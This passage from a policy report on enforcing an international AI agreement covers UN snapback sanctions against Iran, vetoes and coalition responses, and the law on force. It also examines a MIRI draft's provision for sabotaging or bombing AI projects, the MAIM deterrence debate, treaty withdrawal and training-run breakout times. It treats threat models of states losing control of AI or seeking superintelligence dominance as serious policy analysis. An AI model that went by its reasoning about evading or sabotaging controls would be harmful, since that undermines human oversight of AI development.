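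Iran's case shows how long a referral can take even when no permanent member blocks it. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret plant for enriching uranium. On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but delayed reporting it to the Council so that talks could continue. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Council. Russia and China, which had abstained in September, supported the move.

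In July 2006 the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran refused. On 23 December, fifteen months after the Board's finding, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which banned the supply of sensitive nuclear and missile technology to Iran and froze the assets of people and companies in the programme.

Three more rounds of sanctions followed, the last in June 2010. Russia and China voted for each after insisting on weaker terms. Iran kept building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had installed about 19,000 by 2013. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit enrichment and accept wider inspections in return for relief from sanctions, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The Council's sanctions were only partly responsible for this agreement, because the United States and the EU had added much harsher measures of their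 own against Iran's oil sales and banks. The Council endorsed the JCPOA in Resolution 2231 on 20 July.

### A sanction that a veto could not stop

Western governments expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated on the nuclear deal, so the negotiators arranged for the Council to vote on continuing sanctions relief rather than on imposing sanctions. Under the snapback rule in Resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". Mishra explains in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that the Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. Without one, the old sanctions returned automatically, so a veto could block the relief but not the sanctions. Ordinarily, Britain would have needed eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members to impose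 sanctions, but under snapback it could restore them by voting against the resolution. The rule was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

The United States was the first to try to use the rule for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, but it failed. Donald Trump had withdrawn the country from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. On 20 August 2020 the Trump administration notified the Council of Iran's breaches, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the 15 members objected that a state that had left the deal could not use its penalties, and the Council's president took no further action. The administration declared the UN sanctions restored a month later, but almost every other government ignored the declaration, and Joe Biden's administration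 withdrew it in February 2021.

France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), they wrote that Iran's enriched uranium exceeded 8,400 kilograms, more than 40 times the deal's limit. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its most enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but said Iran had not accepted. In June, American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had left inspectors unable to check the most enriched uranium.

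On 19 September the Council voted on continuing the sanctions relief. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same tally on 26 September. Both proposals fell short of the nine votes needed to pass, so the Western powers did not need their vetoes. The snapback rule was still decisive, because Russia and China would surely have vetoed a new sanctions resolution. The sanctions returned on 28 September, which was still Saturday 27 September in New York, the date given in Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025).

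Russia and China say that none of this had legal effect. They argue that the Europeans had broken the deal by keeping their own sanctions and had skipped its dispute procedure, and that Resolution 2231 then expired on schedule. Massoud's *Russia rejects return of UN sanctions on Iran* quotes Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, as saying, "We'll be living in two parallel realities." Britain's ambassador replied that the resolution required only that a participant give notice that it believed Iran had seriously breached its commitments. The wording favours Britain, since it made the participant's own belief the test. But the United States also had a textual argument in 2020, which failed because the other members rejected it. No court has ruled on either claim.

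### Sanctions without a monitor

The restored sanctions formally ban arms sales to Iran, prohibit it from enriching uranium or working on missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and freeze the assets of dozens of people and companies. The United States, Britain and the EU apply them and have added sanctions of their own. Other governments take them at least partly seriously. By June 2026 the Council's sanctions committee had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). China and Russia wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee.

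The committee has done little else. It decides by consensus, so China and Russia could block an update of the sanctions list, the committee's reports and all eight experts whom the UN had proposed to monitor violations. The committee had not met by September, a year after its return, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The 17 September veto then ended the experts' mandate before any had started work. The sanctions themselves have no end date, and Britain repeated its position that they still bind every state in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*.

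This makes it hard to say how widely states comply. The American ambassador says that Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. An editorial from VOA, the American state broadcaster, says Russia also sent attack helicopters in January 2026. Both claims come from a government in conflict with Iran, and the UN has no experts in place to check them.

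Snapback did not bring Iran back into compliance either. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran said it would suspend a new arrangement with inspectors in response. The war that began with further American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 makes it impossible to measure the effect of the sanctions separately. On 9 September the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China, which had supported the 2006 report, voted against this one and maintain that the Council has finished with the subject.

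The quarrel has also disrupted unrelated work. Because members could not agree whether the Iran committee existed, they failed to appoint chairs for any of the Council's committees in 2026. By July this was the longest such gap since records of the appointments began in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Council presidents handled urgent tasks, but committees on other countries went without many of their usual expert briefings. Governments that impose a penalty over the objections of two permanent members should expect similar obstruction.

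On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel had reported evidence that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The sanctions remain in force, since lifting them would take a new resolution that the United States could veto. But monitoring mandates usually last a year, so a permanent member that has broken the sanctions can end the scrutiny by vetoing the mandate's renewal.

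### Writing snapback into an AI agreement

Snapback restores sanctions that the Council has already adopted. The Council had sanctions on Iran to restore because Russia and China had voted for them between 2006 and 2010. No such sanctions exist for AI, so the Council would have to adopt a package when the agreement began and immediately suspend it for states in compliance. Any permanent member could veto the package then, so governments would have to negotiate it as part of the agreement, before any state was accused of a violation.

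The Iranian case suggests that the text should name the states that can trigger snapback and say that a state loses this right when it leaves the agreement. The text should have no expiry date, because the date in Resolution 2231 forced the Europeans to choose by the autumn of 2025 and later let Russia and China argue that the resolution had expired. The inspectors' mandate should continue until the Council votes to end it, with experts appointed by the agreement's technical body, so that inspections are as hard to end as the sanctions. The 30 days between the notice and the return of sanctions would also be too long to stop a training run. A draft could suspend sanctions relief on the day of the notice and restore it if the accusation failed.

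Such a rule could partly work against an ally of a permanent member. The earlier deterrence example assumed a 0.7 chance of detection, a penalty of 100 units and an expected gain of 40. If the violator's patron would veto new sanctions nine times out of ten, and the Council would otherwise always act, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 7. Snapback might raise the chance of a response to 0.8. But if the patron keeps trading and this halves the penalty, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.8 × 50 = 28, still less than the gain of 40. To deter the violation, the sanctions would have to keep a little over 70% of their force. That is plausible for a state that needs Dutch or Japanese equipment, and much less so for one whose patron can supply finished chips.

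The rule would probably fail against a permanent member. China and the United States would each have to approve suspended sanctions on themselves, which is conceivable if both accepted the same terms. But the accused country could then do everything that Russia and China have done over Iran, with far more trade to use as a threat. The legal duty might still discourage smaller countries from reselling chips to the accused country.

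### Going through the General Assembly

In November 1950, after the Soviet Union had begun vetoing resolutions on the Korean War, the General Assembly adopted a procedure called Uniting for Peace. If a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to the peace, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including force where there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any nine Council members can call the session, with no veto, and so can a majority of UN members. Important recommendations need a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions.

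The Security Council can send a dispute to the General Assembly quickly. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, it called an emergency session of the Assembly despite Russia's vote against. Three days is less than the week that a hidden training run needs. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Russia ignored the demand, and the Assembly could not order anyone to impose sanctions.

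The Uniting for Peace procedure worked better in 1956, when Britain and France vetoed Council resolutions on the Suez crisis. The General Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, and both countries withdrew from Egypt within weeks. The United States had opposed the invasion and refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to leave. This pressure probably mattered more than the vote. In an AI case, an Assembly vote could help against a permanent member if another great power was ready to apply pressure. Against a permanent member's ally, a vote would not bind the permanent member, but it could give other governments political cover for sanctions they were already willing to impose.

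Since 2022 the General Assembly has also had to debate every veto within ten working days. Russia and China faced criticism at the 1 October 2026 debate on the Iran vetoes, but the vetoes stood.

### Acting without the Council

The remaining option is for a coalition to do the monitoring itself. After Russia ended the North Korea panel, 11 states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. Its first report, in May 2025, described military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) mentioned a similar team as one possibility for Iran. At the October debate, the American ambassador announced that his government would form a panel and invite others to join, but he did not explain how it would work. Russia cannot veto such a team, but governments outside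 the coalition may discount the team's findings because coalition members chose the investigators.

A coalition could immediately refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to a permanent member's ally, because this needs no UN approval. The permanent member could still replace some of the lost supply if it makes its own chips. A coalition can expect less from sanctions against a permanent member itself. Coalition sanctions have not ended Russia's war in Ukraine, and China would be harder to coerce than Russia because of its control over rare earths.

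A coalition against the United States would need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply much of what American AI companies use and depend on American military protection. The nearest precedent is the oil embargo that Arab states imposed in 1973 over American support for Israel. It helped quadruple the price of oil, but the Arab states ended it after five months without getting the Israeli withdrawal from occupied territory they had demanded.

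## Military force and sabotage

If sanctions are too slow and the Security Council is deadlocked, a government may consider bombing the forbidden project or secretly sabotaging it. A successful attack takes away what the violator hoped to gain faster than tariffs can. International law also restricts attacks more tightly than any other response.

### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be, so a government that threatens to bomb a data centre needs the same legal basis as one that bombs it. The Charter has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, or an ally that asks for help, "if an armed attack occurs". The defender may use only as much force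 as it needs and must report to the Council immediately.

Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada and burned the American steamer *Caroline*, which was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use his words to test whether an attack is imminent. *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (Weller, 2026) sets out a similarly strict rule, under which a state may strike first only when its opponent has prepared its forces for an immediate attack and has decided to launch it. Weller's example is Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967, although historians disagree about whether Egypt was about to attack.

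Some governments claim more freedom to use force before an attack. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration said that the United States could act against a threat even when the time and place of the attack were uncertain. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, listed several factors that bear on whether an attack is imminent, including its likely scale and whether there would be another chance to stop it. Most governments have not accepted the American position. A UN panel concluded in 2004 that a state facing a threat that is not imminent should take its evidence to the Security Council.

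### A data centre as a target

A dangerous training run is not an armed attack under any common reading of Article 51, because it is computation and harms nobody outside the facility while it runs. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that international law limits a state's weapons only where the state has accepted a limit. A state that joined an AI agreement has accepted such a limit, but a violation does not entitle other states to use force, because countermeasures must be peaceful.

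Imminence is also hard to show. Even after the training run finishes, an attack would happen only if the model works as its developers hope and the government decides to use it against someone. A strike to stop the run would therefore fail the *Caroline* test. The result under Wright's factors is less certain, because the possible harm is enormous and there may be no later chance to act, but the probability of an attack may be unknown.

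If the danger is that the developer loses control of the model, there may be no decision to attack for other states to defend against. Similarly, states cannot bomb a neighbouring government's unsafe nuclear reactor in self-defence, even though it endangers them. International law lets states plead necessity when they face a grave and imminent peril, but that plea cannot excuse breaking the most basic rules, which include the ban on aggression.

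Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, take the opposite view in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, so that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. They expect governments' views to change as the danger becomes clearer. That forecast is plausible, but a new rule would need broad acceptance from other states, and few governments have discussed the question so far.

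Sabotage that causes no physical damage is easier to justify. Many governments judge a cyber operation by its effects, so physically destroying chips would probably count as force, but corrupting a calculation probably would not. If the target had already broken an AI agreement, an injured state could defend corrupting its calculations as a countermeasure. The injured state would normally have to demand compliance first, and so lose the element of surprise, unless it could claim urgency.

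### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wanted their draft to be explicit about force because they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging AI development by cyber attack, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military means. The party needs credible evidence that a state or other actor is carrying out, or about to carry out, activities that violate the agreement's main limits and are "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

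Those two conditions are not always both met. The 1,600 chips in the warehouse exceed the limit on unmonitored hardware whatever their purpose, but their owner could claim to be training a weather-forecasting model. A frightened government would infer the purpose from the number of chips instead of looking for evidence of it, as a cautious government would.

The draft treats these actions as a last resort. Trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since the hidden cluster could finish a forbidden run in about a week, the exception would cover many of the cases the article is meant to address. A narrower exception might require the attacker to show that the run would finish before the accused state's deadline for admitting inspectors.

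A party that acts may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a government, taking resources or pursuing wider military aims, and it may not permanently occupy or annex territory. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for stopping. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, when the violator verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or when the acting party itself decides that the threat is over.

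The rule that parties must minimise civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" is looser than the existing law of war, which lets armies attack only military objectives and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive. A commercial data centre that runs hospital software is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action, and it is unclear whether training a dangerous model would meet that test. A treaty between governments can't waive the protection of civilian objects.

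Parties also promise not to treat a "measured" action, even an attack on their own data centres, as a provocation or respond with reprisals or sanctions. The promise applies only if the action met the article's conditions, so a government under attack would say the evidence was false or the damage excessive, and then consider itself free to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can call for sanctions against a party that acted unnecessarily, but the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

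Article XII presents these measures as self-defence under Article 51, and Scher and colleagues also cite the Security Council's Chapter VII powers as a precedent. Neither fits well, because a training run is not an armed attack, and Chapter VII leaves the decision to the Council, whereas Article XII leaves it to each party separately.

Consent is a better basis for using force, at least against states that have joined the agreement. A government may lawfully invite foreign troops, but it is uncertain whether consent given in a treaty still counts if the government later objects. The African Union's founding act of 2000 allows it to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 it approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, partly on that basis. Burundi refused to admit the troops and threatened to fight them, and the African Union dropped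 the plan within weeks.

Narrow consent has a better record than broad consent. In 2004 Liberia, which registers many of the world's merchant ships, agreed to let American officers board Liberian ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. If Liberia does not answer a request within two hours, the Americans may board. An AI agreement could include a similar rule for ships suspected of carrying undeclared chips, which would be much easier to defend than general permission to bomb.

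Article XII also applies to non-parties, but a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the ban on force also prevails over any conflicting treaty. Only the Security Council could provide the missing legal basis. The United States and China could ask it to authorise certain measures when the agreement took effect, but Russia, Britain and France could each veto the request.

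### How governments judged real strikes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs, and that attacking it once it was running would spread radioactive material over the city. The IAEA had not found Iraq in noncompliance. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and recognised Iraq's right to redress but imposed no sanctions. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government objected because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left room to excuse a strike made after those means had failed.

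An attacker in an AI case would repeat Israel's argument about timing. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights to other sites, so bombing the data centre that trained it achieves little. This gives a government a reason to strike before the training run ends, while the evidence of a violation is weakest.

Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox as a precedent. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, starting a day after the head of the UN inspectors reported that it was still not cooperating. They relied on earlier Security Council resolutions, but Russia and China denied that these authorised an attack. The draft's other precedents include Stuxnet, malicious software that American and Israeli agencies reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges. These cases show that states use force and sabotage against weapons programmes,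 but they are weak evidence that other states consider this lawful. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 drew almost no condemnation, but Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018 and offered no legal argument for others to accept or reject.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites nine days later. The finding did not authorise these attacks, and Israel had been preparing its attack for months. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

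Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that Israel's attack on Iran was illegal because Iran had not launched an armed attack, and that the United States therefore could not claim to be defending Israel. Those who consider the attack legal cite earlier fighting. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *America's Airstrikes on Iran*, Iran and its allies had repeatedly fired missiles and drones at Israel since October 2023. The G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia, China and many Arab governments condemned the attack.

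On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a war whose effects were still disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in late November. The strikes targeted political and military leaders as well as the missile and nuclear programmes, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026), and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel called the strikes "preventive", meaning that they were intended to stop Iran from becoming a threat later, as Asia Pacific Report's *Neither preemptive nor legal* (2026) explains. According to Weller, Donald Trump partly justified them by listing hostile Iranian acts going back to the 1979 embassy seizure, but past attacks don't count under Weller's test, which concerns the next attack.

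The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that day that the strikes violated the Charter, according to Associated Press' *US and Israeli attacks on Iran put further strain on international law* (2026). He also condemned Iran's retaliation against other countries in the region. The law professor Marko Milanovic called the strikes "clearly illegal" in Middle East Eye's *Are US-Israeli strikes on Iran legal under international law*. The advocacy group UKLFI, which supports Israel, argues that they were part of an armed conflict already under way, not a new resort to force. The eight months of ceasefire before the attack are a difficulty for that argument. Some commentators accept that the strikes were legally doubtful but defend them on moral grounds, according to The Times of Israel's *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar*.

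A government that attacked an AI project would have a weaker legal case than Israel and the United States had, because the violator probably would not have fired missiles at anyone. But the political backlash might be milder than in 1981, since several important governments declined to condemn the attacks on Iran. The 2026 war also shows that the limits in Article XII might have little effect. Killing a head of state goes well beyond disabling a programme, and under the draft the United States could have blocked a finding that it had broken the rules.

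### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

They argue that a state that alone controlled superintelligence might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before either could happen, starting with covert operations and moving up to open cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state that expected this would not begin a bid for dominance.

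Hendrycks and Khoja add that AI projects are currently easy to attack. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a state racing to develop AI would rather spend on research.

In nuclear deterrence, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks before the other side has attacked anyone. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace, which depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the comparison with nuclear weapons was only meant to help explain the idea, and that American action against Iran's nuclear programme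 is a closer parallel.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubt that a threat to attack AI projects is credible. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The three also argue that the threat gives a state little reason to stop, because it loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked. Suppose a project costs 10 units to run, would gain 40 if it succeeded, and has a 70% chance of being destroyed. Its expected value is 0.3 × 40 − 10 = 2, so a government would still try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racing state would also have to pay to protect its project. If protection cost 5 units and left the odds unchanged, the expected value would fall to −3, so stopping would be better. Protection that made destruction less likely, though, might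 be worth its cost.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage is unlikely to destroy a project. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In AI war games that the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. If four attacks each delayed a 100-day run by five days, it would finish 20 days late, which matters only if the rival can use those days. To do more than delay a project, the attacker would have to threaten broader punishment, with a greater risk of war.

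Another weakness is that a rival's progress may be hard to observe. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that intelligence agencies would watch chips and data centres but might miss a better algorithm, as American officials apparently did before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Progress might also come too quickly to detect, or be spread across many laboratories. An agency could then miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake a national cloud computing programme for one and trigger a needless attack. If each side thought the other might make that mistake, each would be tempted to attack first. Spying also lets a government copy its rival's work, so the rival would resist it.

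Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal. They point out that MAIM includes inspections and talks between rivals, and that in most forecasts AI research systems would take months or years to reach superintelligence. MIRI notes that the threat of attack is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

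Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks's main example is a fleet of AI systems doing research with no human involvement, each generation designing the next. MIRI objects that AI will take over research gradually. If AI systems did 30% of a laboratory's research one year and 45% the next, no single day's change would justify an air strike, and a rival could keep advancing in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can still deter. They note that American generals have suggested the United States might answer a devastating cyber attack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no country has shut down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a grid failure is public, whereas a change in how a laboratory does its research may not be visible from outside.

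MIRI proposes an earlier limit on something visible, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The MIRI draft does this with its limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites. An agreement could give MAIM the clear limit and inspections it lacks. But an earlier limit makes an attack harder to justify legally, because a warehouse of chips is much further from an armed attack than a finished superintelligence is.

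Some critics question whether states would ever feel threatened enough to attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country would gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could widen the gap quickly. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the size of that gap as the main question, because China would have little reason to fear disempowerment if its models stayed nearly as good as American ones. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, and reports that neither government currently seems to foresee a sudden moment of defeat. He would rather see both promise not to attack and make their AI industries able to survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,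 also recommend resilience. Resilience would reduce the temptation to strike, but it would also make attack a weaker last resort for enforcing an agreement.

### Credibility against different violators

The threat of attack is most believable against a small state without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally. Its forbidden project may occupy a single building, which aircraft can destroy if they can reach it. Finding the building is harder, since 1,600 chips fit in an ordinary warehouse. After Osirak and the attacks on Iran, such a government should assume that the United States or Israel might strike without the Council's approval. An American ally might reasonably expect more patience. A state that can disrupt a shipping route or fire missiles at its neighbours can also do serious harm in response to an attack. Iran did both in 2026, although the prospect had not stopped the attack.

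For a small state, seizing chips in transit or cutting power to the site would often be a better threat than bombing, because it does less damage and the attacker is more likely to carry it out. If inspectors are on site, they can switch the chips off, so a strike makes sense only where a government has kept inspectors out.

A nuclear-armed state is much harder to threaten. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. No government has attacked North Korea's nuclear sites since its first nuclear test in 2006. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. In May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan, and in June Ukrainian drones damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, but neither attack threatened a programme that the target's government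 considered essential to its survival.

Even a small risk of nuclear war can outweigh the benefit of delay. Suppose that delaying the project by a year is worth 200 units to the attacker and that a strike has a 60% chance of achieving it, for an expected benefit of 120 units. If the attacker would lose 20,000 units in a nuclear war, the strike is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of war by less than 0.6 percentage points. No intelligence agency can estimate the risk that precisely. Covert sabotage that the target can ignore or deny is a more believable threat, although it would probably only slow the project.

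An open attack on the United States or China is barely credible as routine enforcement. The attacker would have to hit many sites, some of them near cities, and its own data centres would be equally exposed to retaliation. The no-reprisal promise in Article XII would probably not hold after the first strike. Covert sabotage by one superpower against the other is plausible, and the government doing it may not think it needs an agreement to justify it. Sabotage is less useful for enforcing a treaty, because a state that hides its role cannot easily tell the violator which limit it crossed or what it must do to make the sabotage stop. An open attack becomes more believable if a government is convinced that its rival is about to gain the power to destroy it. By then, that government might have only days to decide, and the rival would have strong reason to hide how close it was.

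## Withdrawal from an agreement and breakout time

A state that no longer wants to obey an agreement can hide its violations or withdraw. Once it has withdrawn lawfully, a large training run no longer violates the agreement, and the other parties lose most of their grounds for countermeasures. They may still want to stop the run, but their ability to do so depends on how much warning they get and how quickly the state can train the model.

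### The right to leave

Most arms control treaties let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons, contains such a clause in Article X. A departing member must give three months' notice to all the other members and to the UN Security Council, and describe the events. No court or council has to accept its reasons. The notice period gives other governments time to persuade the member to stay and the Security Council time to act.

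Notice periods vary widely. A state can leave the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice and the Paris climate agreement with a year's notice. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, but a departing state could still prepare during that time. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and its designers spent the next two years planning the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed.

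If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In either case, a state may leave after 12 months' notice. Article 62 also lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke suggests this might apply to an AI agreement if a non-member state gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

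Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal ends a state's future duties but not its responsibility for violations it committed as a member. The Security Council affirmed this for the NPT in 2009, in Resolution 1887. If a state hid 1,600 chips in March and gave notice in April, other parties could still demand reparation after it left, which might include deleting any model it had trained on those chips. But they would probably lose the right to send inspectors, and with it their best means of finding out what the state did next.

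### North Korea's two exits

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X on 12 March 1993, weeks after the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected nuclear sites. It cited that request and a military exercise by the United States and South Korea. The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. On 11 June, one day before the exit would have taken effect, North Korea agreed in talks with American officials to suspend its withdrawal.

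North Korea stayed in the NPT for nearly ten more years. In January 2003, after the Agreed Framework collapsed, it announced that it was leaving the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The treaty does not say whether a state can pause a notice and resume it later. Critics replied that North Korea had cancelled the old notice by staying, so it had to give a new one and wait another three months.

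On that reading, the withdrawal took effect in April 2003, if it took effect at all. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal and that the United States considers North Korea to be violating the treaty. The members have avoided deciding whether the withdrawal is valid. At their 2003 meeting, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate in his custody so that nobody had to rule on whether to display it.

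The legal dispute mattered less than the slow response. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council discussed the case on 9 April, the day before a full three months' notice would have ended, but China opposed action and the Council took none. Six governments, including North Korea's, then held talks. In September 2005 North Korea promised to return to the treaty, but it tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

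Five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology and luxury goods, demanded that it retract its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and ordered it to follow the treaty's rules. North Korea had to obey as a UN member, whether or not it was still a party to the treaty, but it carried out five more tests by 2017. Other governments agreed on sanctions only after the first test, which came 45 months after the withdrawal.

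Iran may be the next country to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). After the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council in September 2026, 130 members of parliament called for withdrawal under Article X, according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. They argued that accepting inspections had brought Iran no security and only helped its enemies choose targets. The Russian newspaper Kommersant pointed out that passing a law would not itself end Iran's membership, because Iran would still have to give three months' notice. On 23 November a senior member of parliament said parliament would pass the law as soon as Iran's leaders decided to leave, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.

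### How long a breakout takes

Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to stop complying and its reaching the prohibited capability. For AI, it is roughly the time needed to prepare plus the time needed to train:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

If each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them perform 10^20 a second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. The table gives the training time for other clusters.

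| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 1,600 | 7 days | 72 days | 2 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |

These times assume that all the chips work together without losses and that the first attempt succeeds. A real project would also need time to remove monitoring equipment, reconnect chips, collect data and run experiments, although a government could do some of this secretly beforehand. Nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would require, so the table gives only the time to reach a given amount of training.

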